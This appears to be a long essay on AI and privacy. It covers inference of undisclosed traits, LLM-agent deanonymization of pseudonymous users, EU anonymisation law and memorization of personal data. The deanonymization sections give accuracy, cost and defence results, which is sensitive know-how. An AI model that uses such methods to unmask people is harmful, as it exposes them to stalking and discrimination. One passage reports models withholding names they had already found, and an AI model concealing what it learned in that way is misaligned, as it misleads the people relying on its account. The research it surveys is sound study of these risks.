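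On this view anonymous data is dangerous too. To learn which Facebook "likes" go with depression, a company needs many examples of the two together but nobody's name, and the GDPR does not restrict data that is truly anonymous. In a talk that TU Wien (2023) hosted, Mühlhoff applied the idea to trained models that companies reuse for new purposes, and to people who were never in the training data. (Language models can make such predictions from ordinary writing.)

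### Does learning a general truth wrong anyone?

Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021) argue in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* that an inference of this kind does not invade anyone's privacy. They imagine Mr. S, a 40-year-old smoker. Before he was born, researchers discovered that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who knows that he smokes can infer that his risk is raised. They write that to call this discovery a violation of his privacy "is to define science to be a privacy attack".

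Bun and colleagues were defending the US Census Bureau's adoption of differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can affect published results. Critics had used census figures to predict the ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their names and addresses. The predictions were about as accurate with the new protection as without it, and the critics took this as a sign that the protection was failing. Bun and colleagues argued that it was working as intended, because it hid each person's answers while preserving the general pattern. The prediction about a voter may change if she moves across the country, so in their view it concerns the relationship between names, places and ethnicity rather than her in particular.

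They seem to be right about learning. If every smoker had a claim against anyone who studied smoking, a single refusal could block research that benefits smokers most. Similarly, the forum member who refuses has no obvious complaint if doctors learn from other patients that changing medication can bring seizures back.

She may have a complaint about how someone uses the finding. An employer might turn her down because of it, or an insurer might charge Mr. S more. Mühlhoff calls the step from a fact about a population to a judgment about one person the "prediction gap", and argues that traditional statistics does not justify taking it. That claim is too strong, because "his risk is above average" is an ordinary statement of probability that the evidence supports. The problem arises when a company takes the probability as a fact about him, or uses it to treat him worse. Han and Wang argue in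 *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees* that accurate inference from other people's records can disclose something private about an individual, and that differential privacy assumes this is not a violation.

Mühlhoff's definition includes some predictions that few people would call violations. A doctor who estimates an unconscious patient's risk of a stroke and treats her before other patients has predicted personal information without her knowledge and treated her differently from others. The purpose of a prediction therefore has to matter as well.

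Someone who thinks the wrong lies in how predictions are used might regulate employers and insurers and leave training alone. Mühlhoff wants limits on building predictive models too, since a company can apply a finished one to millions of people at almost no extra cost. Which approach is better probably depends on what the model is for. Knowing about the link between smoking and cancer has saved many lives, and it would be absurd to suppress that knowledge because an insurer might misuse it. A tool built to guess people's sexual orientation has few good uses, so there is little reason to wait for someone to misuse it before restricting it. General-purpose models are harder to classify because the same model can serve both kinds of purpose.

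### When every step is lawful

Regulating harmful uses works only if someone can identify which use caused the harm. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which this is difficult. It defines a "compositional privacy harm" by three conditions. First, each step in a chain is lawful by itself. Second, the harm would not have happened if any step had been missing. Third, the steps together carry information out of the setting in which a person shared it, against that setting's norms or a law that protects the information, with a real effect on the person.

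Their main example concerns X, a cancer survivor whose country's law lets survivors keep a past diagnosis from insurers. X turns on a chatbot's memory feature and tells it about a fear that the cancer will return. Later, X asks it for help with an insurance questionnaire. The answers it drafts don't mention cancer, but they refer to regular hospital follow-ups and a "health-related" career break. X submits them, and the insurer's software puts X in a higher risk category.

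X agreed to the memory feature, asked for the help and sent in the form. Reviewers of the chatbot company would check whether it stores X's notes securely, and reviewers of the insurer would check how its software handles the answers it receives. Neither review would show that X had lost the protection of the law. KC and colleagues contrast this with ordinary cumulative risk, such as the risk from two systems with weak security, where an inspector could find a fault in either one.

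The GDPR forbids companies to reuse data for a purpose incompatible with the original one, and a regulator might decide that the chatbot company in this example broke that rule when its product used a conversation about fear to fill in a form. KC and colleagues reply that "personalised assistance" is a broad enough purpose to cover both the conversation and the form. If a court disagreed, one step would be unlawful and the case would no longer fit their definition. X could also have read the answers more carefully. The paper is an argument about European law and includes no experiments, so it does not show how often such chains occur.

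KC and colleagues attribute the harm to X's own information moving between settings. Other people's data probably contributes too. An insurer can infer a higher risk from hospital follow-ups and a career break only if it knows how often they accompany serious illness, and it would normally learn that from other customers' records.

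## What can models infer that people never disclosed?

Insurers and retailers draw conclusions like these from their own customer records. A language model can draw many of them from a few lines of ordinary writing, and anyone with a chatbot can ask for them. Researchers use the term "attribute inference" for working out facts that a person did not state, such as their age, health or location.

Suppose a man posts this on a forum for dog owners: "My sister in Denver keeps calling an hour too early because our clocks never change. It was 112 degrees at dinnertime, so the dog only gets walked before dawn. I finished high school the year the Berlin Wall came down and I don't remember summers like this."

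He doesn't say where he lives or how old he is. But Hawaii and most of Arizona are the only parts of the fifty states that don't change their clocks, and Hawaii has never recorded a temperature as high as the one he mentions. That leaves the Arizona desert, probably near Phoenix. He was finishing high school when the Berlin Wall came down in 1989, and Americans usually finish at about 18, so he is about 55. A well-informed reader could work this out, but hardly anyone reading about dogs would bother.

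### Guessing from Reddit comments

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) measured how well language models infer personal details from what people write online. They took 520 Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments and labelled by hand whatever they could work out about each user's age, sex, location, birthplace, education, occupation, income and relationship status. While labelling, they could see which forum each comment came from and could use a search engine for the harder cases, but they gave the nine models they tested only the comments.

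The best model, GPT-4, matched the human label with its first guess 85.5% of the time and within three guesses 95.2% of the time. It was most accurate on sex (97.8%) and least accurate on income (62.5%), with location at 86.2%. In one example from Staab and colleagues, someone complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, and GPT-4 infers that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre. They estimate that using the model costs 1/100 as much as human labelling and takes 1/240 of the time.

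The 85.5% figure measures how often GPT-4 agreed with human readers, counting only the 1,066 labels those readers were fairly sure of. That is about two labels per profile, out of a possible eight, from forums the researchers chose because people there tend to reveal things about themselves. The figure therefore doesn't measure how much GPT-4 could infer about a typical user. Where a careful reader could work something out, the model usually could too, for far less money.

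Staab and colleagues also ran the comments through a commercial anonymisation tool that removed places, dates, ages, numbers and organisations. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%. The tool helped most where the commenter had more or less stated the fact, cutting accuracy from 85.0% to 43.9%. On the hardest cases accuracy fell only from 69.2% to 61.5%, but this comparison means little because it rests on 23 labels at most. In the invented post, such a tool would probably remove "Denver" and "112" but might well leave the clocks.

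Nearly all of this research uses social media posts. *SPARC* (2026), which introduces a collection of transcribed speech, notes that earlier datasets did not cover speech, even though people may be less careful when talking than when writing.

### Is the model inferring anything real?

The claim that AI can infer "everything from everything" is much bolder than the claim that it can guess a person's city. Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) object to it in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*. They also reject the conclusion some privacy scholars draw from it, that the law should stop distinguishing sensitive data from other data. They argue that many of the best-known results rest on "conceptual overfitting", in which developers force a complicated concept onto whatever data is easy to get.

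In one of Engelmann and Nissenbaum's examples, researchers paid online workers to fill in a depression questionnaire and share their social media photographs. They trained a model to link the scores to the colours in the photographs, and reported that it had found markers of depression. But the model had only learned to predict a questionnaire score, which falls well short of a diagnosis. A clinician would also interview the patient, take a medical history and look for other causes. Another project used a phone's motion sensor to guess how someone was walking and then used the walk to guess their mood, so an error in the first guess carried over into the second. Engelmann and Nissenbaum also ask what accuracy would be high enough, and whether telling Democrats from Republicans by their faces 72% of the time reveals anything about politics.

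Agarwalla and Sayer (2026), in *Hidden Signals in Language*, trained simple classifiers on more than a million Reddit comments to predict users' sex, age, country and personality type. The classifiers did better than always guessing the most common answer, and they predicted sex, age and country somewhat better than personality type. Users had assigned themselves the personality types using the Myers-Briggs scheme, which many psychologists distrust. Some of the signal also came from open disclosures, such as "I'm a single male".

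The objection applies strongly to inferences about depression, personality and political conviction, where the label used to train the model may be wrong or may oversimplify. It applies much less to location, age or birthplace, which are matters of fact, such as whether the man with the dog lives near Phoenix. A person's name is even easier to check, and the most striking recent results are about names.

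### From a profile to a name

Models had already become good at profiling people. For example, AutoProfiler, a system of cooperating AI agents, reportedly extracted personal attributes from pseudonymous accounts with 85–92% accuracy. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) asked whether models could also identify the people they profiled.

Guesses about anonymous users are hard to check, so the researchers began with 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. They summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and asked an AI agent with web search to identify the person. The agent correctly identified 226 users (67%), named the wrong person for 25 and gave no name for the rest, so 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost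 between $1 and $4.

Lermen and colleagues also tried the agent on real interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, which Anthropic had published after removing some details to protect them. Of the 33 scientists who talked about their past research, the agent seems to have correctly identified nine and misidentified two. The researchers had to judge these matches by hand, so the count is less certain than the one for Hacker News.

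In a larger experiment, researchers worked in the other direction, starting from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looking for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. The system answered only when it was confident enough for 99% of its answers to be right (99% precision). It found 45.1% of the people (its recall), compared with 0.1% for the classical method. That method is based on a well-known attack that matched anonymous Netflix ratings with public film reviews. It needs facts laid out in a table, whereas a language model can compare prose.

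The results were weaker when there was less to compare. Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' comments about films into two halves, as if each user had two accounts, and tried to match the halves using only the films and opinions mentioned. At 99% precision, they matched 2.8% of users. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both halves and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. When they instead split users' general comments into two periods a year apart, they matched about a third of users at 99% precision.

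### How far these results carry over

Lermen and colleagues say that the Hacker News profiles in their study are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. Someone who links to their own CV has probably not been careful about what else they post. The researchers expect recall to be lower for ordinary users but see no reason for the system to make more wrong guesses about them.

Even if that is right, the names the agent gives would be less reliable. If it correctly identified only a tenth as many people, about 23 of the 338, and still named the wrong person 25 times, more than half of its names would be wrong.

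The same thing happens when most of the people an attacker looks for are not in the pool at all. Let π be the share who are in it. Let T be the share of those whom the system names correctly, M the share whom it names wrongly, and F the share of absent people to whom it gives any name. Then, as Lermen and colleagues show,

precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F).

With T at 45% and both M and F at 0.45%, precision is 99% if everyone is in the pool, but 50% if only one person in a hundred is.

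An attacker can respond by accepting only the most confident matches. Lermen and colleagues calculate that, on their Reddit data, this would still find about 9% of the people who could be found, with 90% of accepted matches correct, even if only one search in 10,000 had a correct answer. This is probably the least reliable estimate in the paper. It requires F, the rate of false matches for users with no correct match, to be about one in a million, but they tested only 5,000 such users, far too few to measure a rate that low.

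This is little comfort to people who are easy to find. As Lermen and colleagues acknowledge, a good investigator would use the same clues. Pseudonyms used to protect most people because nobody would spend hours identifying them, but that work now takes much less effort.

### Interviews with a known answer

In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) dealt with the missing answers by using invented interviews. They picked 822 real people who had answered questions on Reddit under their own identities, and had a model write an interview about work for each person, using public facts but no direct identifiers. Human judges could not tell these interviews from real ones. Wen and Li then told fifteen configurations of recent models to identify the speakers.

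The five best models were right 47–48% of the time. Two of them were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so no company can refuse the request. The models' confidence ratings were also a fairly good guide to accuracy. For the six strongest configurations with web search, 18–45% of all proposed names were correct, compared with 89–97% of the names marked as high-confidence.

These speakers had all chosen to be public, and Wen and Li warn against treating the results as an estimate for the population. Their work on real interviews supports this warning. They went through all 1,250 interviews that Anthropic had published, with scientists, creative professionals and other workers, and could verify matches for only 43 (3.4%). Some correct matches may have escaped verification, but the gap between the two results is still large.

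The researchers also tested defences on 143 interviews whose speakers had already been identified by at least one configuration. After standard software masked the names, places and organisations, at least one model still identified 85.3% of the speakers. Replacing identifying details with false ones worked better, cutting average accuracy from 75.1% to 34.2%, but it makes the interviews partly untrue. An instruction to respect privacy cut accuracy to 21.6%, but in 37% of the cases where a model then withheld the name, it had already found it in its searches.

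### Why staying out of the training data does not help

Even if the man with the dog had kept everything he wrote out of every training set, someone could still paste his post into a chatbot. The model learned about Arizona's clocks from what thousands of other people wrote, and it can apply that information to his post. Staab and colleagues point out that a model can leak memorised text only if the text was in its training data, but it can draw inferences from any text it receives. Consent to training therefore gives him no control over this risk. He would need some control over who can access his posts or what they may do with them.

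People whom a model learned about in training are an exception. Without web search, three of the open-weight models in *AgentDoxx* identified 15–28% of the speakers from training alone. Excluding those people from the training data might have prevented some of these identifications. But that would have required removing every page about them, including pages other people wrote, and an attacker could still turn web search back on.

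*Inferences and the Right to Privacy* discusses an "Inference Principle", on which a person who waives privacy over some information also waives it over whatever others infer from it. On this principle, the man would have consented to the inference when he posted. The principle is plausible for easy inferences, such as concluding that someone who posts wedding photographs is married. It is harder to accept for the hook turn, because the man may not have known that the phrase was local. A waiver that covers conclusions he could not have foreseen looks a lot like consent without the requirement that the person be informed.

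### Anonymous data as a way around consent

The GDPR does not cover anonymous data, so an organisation that anonymises its records can reuse or publish them without asking anyone, although it still needs a legal basis for anonymising them. This made anonymisation an attractive alternative to consent, and its value depends on how hard it is to identify the people in the records.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body of EU privacy regulators, issued draft guidance on anonymisation in July 2026. According to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, the consultation ran until 30 October, and the final version is to replace a 2014 opinion. Under the draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), data counts as anonymous if it passes all three of the EDPB's tests.

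*No record isolation* means the data contains no combination of attributes unique to one person. A "record" is everything in the data known to relate to the same individual. A table of ages and postcodes can meet this condition if enough people share each combination, but a forum member's collected posts almost never will, because nobody else has written the same things.

*No linkage* means that nobody can join the records to other information about the same people. Software once needed matching columns to join records, such as a date of birth in both tables, but the match between LinkedIn and Hacker News did not require any.

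*No inference* means that nobody can draw a "specific and meaningful" inference from the data. An inference is specific if it concerns a single identifiable person. To be meaningful, it must also be liable to affect that person's rights or interests and depend on the data rather than on general knowledge. In the EDPB's example, someone might conclude from the statement that green is a popular colour that Connor likes green, but this does not make the statement personal data about Connor. One way to check whether an inference depends on a person's data is to remove their records and see whether it can still be drawn. Bun and colleagues made a similar distinction for Mr. S, the smoker. The inference from the post about the dog did depend on the person's data, because without the post nobody could have placed its author in Arizona.

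Data that fails a test may still be anonymous if no one is reasonably likely to identify a person from it, given the cost, time and technology involved. The experiments matter most for judging that likelihood. The EDPB expects AI agents to reduce both the time and the cost, and at a few dollars a profile, the effort would be hard to call disproportionate. The draft also says that data becomes personal again if the risk of identification rises enough, so a dataset that was anonymous when published in 2015 may not be anonymous now.

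In another of the EDPB's examples, someone infers the salaries of all the employees in a large organisation but gets only one right, and cannot tell which. The EDPB does not count this as a successful inference. The confidence scores in *AgentDoxx* matter here too, because this defence fails if a model's scores show which of its guesses are reliable.

Anonymisation has become weaker, but it still has uses. The EDPB judges identifiability separately for each party that might hold the data, so records in a research institute with strict access controls can be anonymous there even if they would not be on the open web. Averages over large groups are usually much safer than individual records. Careful editing can also work. Lermen and colleagues cite a study in which even the best models struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions. A public collection of conversations with only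 the names removed is probably the hardest to defend.

### Sensitive facts that nobody stated

Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to data revealing such things as health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. Organisations may process this data only if an exception applies, such as explicit consent. In *Case C-184/20 Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had to decide whether this protection covers facts that the data only implies.

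Lithuanian law required people who received public funds to declare their interests, including those of a "spouse, cohabitee or partner", and the authorities published the declarations online. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* reports that the case arose when someone was penalized for failing to file one. Although a partner's name is not sensitive in itself, a reader can often deduce the declarant's sexual orientation from it. The court therefore held that publishing the name indirectly reveals sensitive information and that the prohibition in Article 9 applies, according to Van Bael & Bellis's *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data*.

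The ruling protects people when someone publishes facts that reveal sensitive information without stating it, but its scope is hard to limit. If a text is sensitive whenever a capable reader could deduce something sensitive from it, then a great deal of ordinary writing becomes sensitive once the reader can use a language model, and a developer who scrapes it would need explicit consent or another exception. Engelmann and Nissenbaum worry that the category would then cover so much that it no longer guides anyone. Their own argument suggests a limit. A partner's name reveals something in one short and usually reliable step, whereas the colours in someone's photographs may reveal nothing about their health. Courts could ask how reliable the inference is before they treat the data as sensitive.

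*A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2018) proposes regulating inferences directly. The proposal covers inferences that invade privacy or damage a reputation, and ones that are hard to verify but are used in important decisions. A company would have to explain in advance why the data is an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. The person affected could challenge an unreasonable inference afterwards.

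This has an advantage over consent because it does not require the person to foresee anything. It also covers both inaccurate and accurate predictions. A lender that used the depression model would have trouble showing that the model was reliable. The insurer that put the cancer survivor in a higher risk category might have accurate statistics, but it would still have to explain why a career break was an acceptable basis for judging health.

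The right would do little about stalkers, because no regulator oversees them and they will not file justifications. In *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference*, Ogbogu (2026) proposes requiring companies that deploy models at scale to audit what those models can infer about people from ordinary interactions. *AgentDoxx* suggests that such audits are feasible. An audit could lead a company to put better safeguards on its chatbot, but a stalker could switch to one of the open-weight models, which did about as well.

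## What do models memorize about the people in their training data?

A model can memorize only text it was trained on, so if the woman on the epilepsy forum could keep every copy of her post out of the training data, no model could memorize it. Requiring consent to training could therefore protect people better against memorization than against inference, since a model can also draw inferences from text it was never trained on. How much protection it would provide depends on how often models memorize personal details and whether anyone can predict which ones.

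### Memorization and extraction

A model has memorized a training sequence (a run of tokens) when its parameters encode information about that particular sequence. The model then gives the sequence a higher probability than general predictability can explain. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce a memorized sequence in its output. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) describe memorization as a property of the trained model and extraction as an observable consequence of it. They find the word "memorization" unfortunate because it suggests a person studying for an exam, while researchers mean only that a piece of training data has left a strong enough imprint on the parameters.

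A model's probability for a whole sequence is the product of its probabilities for each token in turn. For tokens w₁ to wₙ after a prompt c,

p(w₁, …, wₙ | c) = p(w₁ | c) × p(w₂ | c, w₁) × … × p(wₙ | c, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁).

Training reduces a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the product of the token probabilities, so training on a post directly raises the post's probability. This product shrinks quickly as the text gets longer. If a model gives each token a probability of 0.3, a ten-token ending has a probability of about six in a million, and a 50-token ending about 7 × 10⁻²⁷. If training raises each token's probability to 0.95, the 50-token ending has a probability of about 8%.

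A model can assign high probability to text it hasn't memorized. For example, a model that wasn't trained on a particular business letter can still complete its phrase "please do not hesitate to" correctly. To tell memorization from good guessing, researchers need to know how well the model predicts similar text that wasn't in its training data.

### Comparing seen text with unseen text

In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) turn this comparison into a formal test. They first describe methods that can wrongly suggest memorization. A capable model asked to repeat a sentence in its prompt will do so equally well whether the sentence is new or from its training data. Another published method searches for a short prompt that makes a model produce a chosen sentence. It worked for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but it also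 worked for a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model's training had ended.

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model has memorized a forum post from 2022. As controls, she collects 999 posts of the same length from the same forum, all written after the model's training data ended. She gives the model the opening of each control and calculates the probability it assigns to the real ending, then does the same with the 2022 post. If she accepts a 1% false-positive rate, she uses the tenth-highest control probability as her threshold. She claims memorization only if the probability for the 2022 post is above that threshold.

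It is the tenth highest because of how the ranks work out. If the model had never seen the 2022 post, its score would be just one more draw from the same pool, equally likely to land at any of the 1,000 ranks. It beats the tenth-highest control only by landing in the top ten, and the chance of that is 10 in 1,000. (In general, with N controls and a false-positive rate α, the threshold is the control ranked α(N + 1), rounded down.)

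The 1% false-alarm rate applies to each post separately, so a researcher who tested 100,000 unseen posts would expect about 1,000 false alarms. A score below the threshold doesn't rule out memorization, since a different prompt might reveal it. The controls also have to be similar to the tested posts and truly unseen, which is hard to ensure when people quote old posts in new ones.

Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training period and 5,000 from the following year. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and let it continue with its most likely words. It reproduced the next ten tokens of 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.84% of the unseen ones, so about 24% of the apparent hits can be explained without memorization. When they counted only 50-token matches, the rates fell to 0.74% and 0.04%, and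 the one supposedly unseen passage that the model reproduced turned out to be in the training data. Longer matches are rarer but much better evidence of memorization, which is a reason to distrust studies that count short matches without controls.

### Memorized but out of reach

Cooper and colleagues paired four books in the training data of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with newer books by the same authors. They set each threshold at the highest probability the model gave any 50-token passage in the newer book, after removing quotations from older works. The thresholds were as low as 10⁻²⁷, which is about what ordinary prose would score at a probability of 0.3 per token. By this test, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, but almost none of a less famous thriller among the four. A threshold based on one newer book doesn't guarantee any particular error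 rate, but more than half of each bestseller exceeded its threshold by a wide margin.

A passage can be far above such a threshold and still never appear in anyone's chat window. If it has probability p on each query, the chance of seeing it at least once in n queries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance,

n = log(0.05) / log(1 − p).

At p = 0.001, this takes about 3,000 queries, which a person could automate in an afternoon. At p = 10⁻²¹, it takes about 3 × 10²¹ queries, which would last nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand queries a second. Cooper and colleagues therefore call a sequence "extractably memorized" only if it passes the comparison and would also turn up within a realistic number of queries. With a limit of 100,000 queries, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* was extractable word for word, less than a fifth of the share that was memorized.

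The model may encode the woman's post in a way that a researcher with access to the probabilities can detect but no ordinary user will ever see. A very low probability is reassuring but not a guarantee, because there are ways to search a model other than random sampling.

### What makes memorization more likely

The cleanest evidence on what causes memorization comes from models that researchers trained to study it. For *Hubble* (2025), Wei, Godbole and colleagues trained pairs of models on the same web text, but added invented biographies, chat logs and book passages to the training data of one model in each pair. They chose at random which texts to insert and whether each would appear once, four times or more, up to 256 times. They left out other texts from the same sources, so they could attribute differences to the insertions.

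Memorization depended heavily on repetition, but also on the size of the corpus, the size of the model, and when the texts appeared in training. The same number of copies had less effect in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion, and a model with 8 billion parameters memorized texts after fewer repetitions than one with 1 billion. The final model did not retain inserted texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training. It retained those from the last quarter especially well.

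Wei and colleagues recommend diluting sensitive data in a larger corpus and placing it early in training. Dilution fits awkwardly with consent, because it protects each person by collecting more data from everyone else. If a developer trained the same model only on data from people who had agreed, each record would make up a larger share of the smaller corpus, and the model would probably memorize more about those people. The developer could offset this by training a smaller model, but it would be less capable.

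Rarity can also raise memorization, for a different reason than repetition does. A model needs many exposures to learn a long string word for word, but it may have to learn an unusual example individually because nothing else in the data resembles it.

### Why a model might need to memorize

Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that this second kind of memorization may be necessary for the best accuracy. The paper is about classifiers, which assign a label to each example, such as a diagnosis to a scan. A classifier memorizes an example's label if it predicts that label correctly when the example is in its training data but probably wouldn't otherwise.

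Much real data has a long tail of many rare kinds of case that each appear only once or twice. If a training set contains one scan of a rare tumour, the learning algorithm usually can't determine whether the scan is a mistake or the only example of a kind that will recur. Suppose there are 10,000 such one-off examples, and each one's kind makes up a millionth of future cases. A classifier that ignored them all would get up to 1% of future cases wrong (10,000 × 0.000001) that it could have got right. If the goal is accuracy, it is better to memorize all of them, including some that turn out to be useless.

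Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, found that image classifiers memorized mislabelled pictures and oddities, but also examples that significantly improved accuracy on similar pictures in the test set. This effect should be larger for under-represented groups, since the classifier has fewer other examples of them to learn from. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorizing rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

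So there may be a trade-off between privacy and accuracy for people with rare conditions. But *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cautions that it is unclear how far the theory applies to more typical datasets. The theory also concerns labels, which contain much less information than texts. A model that helps patients may need to learn that a particular change of medication can bring seizures back, even if only one person has reported it. Feldman's argument does not show that the model also needs to learn her town or her sister's commute.

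### How much room there is

To measure the most a model could memorize, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on random strings of tokens. Random strings contain no patterns to learn, so any improvement in predicting them must come from memorization. The models memorized more until they reached a limit of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

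*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method with random labels and got about 0.8 bits, so the figure depends on the set-up. At the higher figure, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 29 billion bits. That is about 0.002 bits for each of 15 trillion training tokens, so such a model can't have memorized most of its training data.

This is good evidence that a model is not a compressed copy of the web, but it doesn't show that any one person's details are safe from memorization. A random ten-digit phone number takes about 33 bits, so the same 29 billion bits could hold nearly 900 million of them, or about 190 million at the lower estimate. A real model needs most of its capacity for other things, but it would still have room to memorize a few million people's details.

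Morris and colleagues also trained models on real text, after carefully removing duplicates. With enough data, the models completed training passages about as often as unseen ones, and Morris and colleagues concluded that all the remaining apparent extraction was due to generalization. Cooper and colleagues object that some of the "unseen" passages probably had near-duplicates in the training data, and that failing to find memorization with one procedure doesn't rule out finding it with another. The two results may be partly compatible, since a typical passage that appears once in a huge corpus may leave no measurable trace, while a bestseller quoted on thousands of sites leaves a strong one. Most personal details fall somewhere between these two cases.

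### Email addresses, phone numbers and biographies

*Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of how much personal information models memorize. The researchers hand-checked 483 real email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (which identify devices on the internet) in the Pile, a public training set. They then gave Pythia-6.9B, a model trained on it, up to 80 tokens of the text before each one. The model reproduced 13.6% of them exactly, including nearly 20% of the email addresses and 14% of the IP addresses, but only about 4% of the phone numbers, or about six. The smallest model tested, with 160 million parameters, reproduced 2.7% overall.

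Subramani and colleagues estimate that the Pile contains about 12.6 million email addresses, so even a low rate of memorization would affect a lot of people. But they didn't test addresses that were absent from the training data, and email addresses are often easy to guess. If the text before an address gives someone's full name and employer, a model may be able to produce the address without having memorized it.

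Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that most apparent leaks occur because the prompt already contains much of the answer. They tested older multilingual models on text in 32 languages and measured how much of each address or number was already in the prompt. The largest model reproduced about 1% of email addresses and 0.2% of phone numbers. When it reproduced an email address, the prompt already contained a string matching 90% of it on average, compared with 50% when it failed. Many of the phone numbers it reproduced came after a nearly identical fax number. In cases where the overlap was under half, the success rate fell to almost zero. The models could also reconstruct addresses they had never seen if the clues were strong enough.

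This seriously weakens the figure for email addresses in Pythia, but doesn't reduce it to nothing. Excluding every prompt with strong clues also excludes addresses that the model had memorized but could also have guessed. A matched comparison would keep those prompts and test whether the model did better on them than on equally easy unseen ones. A correctly guessed address is as much of a nuisance to the person concerned as a memorized one, but refusing consent to training would prevent only memorization.

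*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, addresses part of this problem. The researchers gave models extra training on emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron and left out prompts that contained another email address. They used 3,000 prompts for each type of detail. A standard model with 1.1 billion parameters had at least an even chance of producing each of 213 email addresses within 10,000 queries, but only five phone numbers met that threshold. The counts were 16 and zero for a diffusion model of the same size, which fills in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. So the risk also depends on the type of model. But extra training on a small, private collection is a more severe test than a single appearance on the web, so companies that adapt models to their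 own emails should probably worry more about memorization than people who post on forums.

*Hubble* avoids the problem of guessing because Wei and colleagues made up the people and chose at random whose biographies to include. Each biography listed details such as a birthplace, a university, a birthday and an email address. When a biography appeared 16 times in 100 billion tokens of training text, the larger model supplied a missing detail with close to 100% accuracy if the attacker already knew most of the others. Accuracy was much lower when the attacker knew only the name. If only a record's share of the corpus mattered, that rate would correspond to 2,400 copies in 15 trillion tokens, the amount used to train Llama 3. Larger models memorize after fewer repetitions, so the true number for a leading model is probably lower, but nobody has measured it.

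Wei and colleagues also trained a model on differently worded versions of each biography instead of exact copies, and it still learned the details. For biographies that appeared many times, it answered better from the name alone than the model trained on identical copies. With varied wording, a model seems to learn the facts rather than one fixed string.

None of these experiments used a model close to today's best. Together, they suggest that models rarely memorize a detail that appeared once, often memorize one that appeared many times, and memorize email addresses much more easily than phone numbers.

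### Is the risk small enough to ignore?

The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), an American think tank, thinks the risk from memorization is small and manageable. ICLE's *LLMs Are Not Databases* (2026) argues that models rarely reproduce training text, that the text they do reproduce mostly appears many times in the data, and that developers can reduce the problem by removing duplicates, choosing data more carefully and filtering outputs. On this view, the people most at risk are those with a large online presence, such as academics and journalists, and one-off facts about private individuals are unlikely to surface. ICLE therefore thinks privacy law should regulate what a model discloses rather than its parameters.

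The evidence supports much of this, including the emphasis on repetition and the warning against treating every true statement about a person as a leak. If a model would take longer than the age of the universe to generate a sequence, the sequence's presence in the parameters harms nobody, whether or not a court decides that the model contains it.

ICLE cites a 2021 study in which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated 600,000 samples from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and confirmed 604 cases of memorized text, a rate of about 0.1%. That rate is a minimum, because the researchers checked only the 1,800 samples they considered most likely to contain memorized text. A third of those did, so the true rate is probably between 0.1% and a third. ICLE also gives a figure of 1–4% for recent models, but acknowledges that it comes from tests on ordinary text, which don't show how easily someone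 could obtain sensitive personal information.

ICLE lists phone numbers among the predictable strings that models reproduce most easily, but they were the hardest for models to reproduce of the details that Subramani and colleagues tested. ICLE therefore overstates the risk to phone numbers. The claim about removing duplicates, however, understates the risk to personal details. Standard tools delete identical or nearly identical passages, but the model trained on reworded biographies learned people's details without any identical copies. Removing duplicates may therefore protect a book better than it protects a person.

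A low rate of memorization can also mean many victims. If a model memorized one in a thousand of the email addresses in the Pile, that would still be more than 12,000 addresses. Safeguards don't catch everything, and researchers have recovered memorized text from deployed commercial products. Some people also have a large online presence they didn't choose. Hundreds of news sites may have repeated a crime victim's name and address even though she posted nothing herself.

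ICLE is probably right that the average person has little to fear from memorization, and certainly less than from inference. But the average is a poor guide to the risk for people whose details others have copied many times, and they are the ones who most need protection.

### What a consent form could tell people

A forum operator asking the woman for consent could tell her that a model might memorize her post, but not whether it will. Memorization depends on how many copies of the post exist, how large the model and the rest of the corpus will be, and when the post appears in training. The operator knows none of this when asking, and the developer may not have decided yet.

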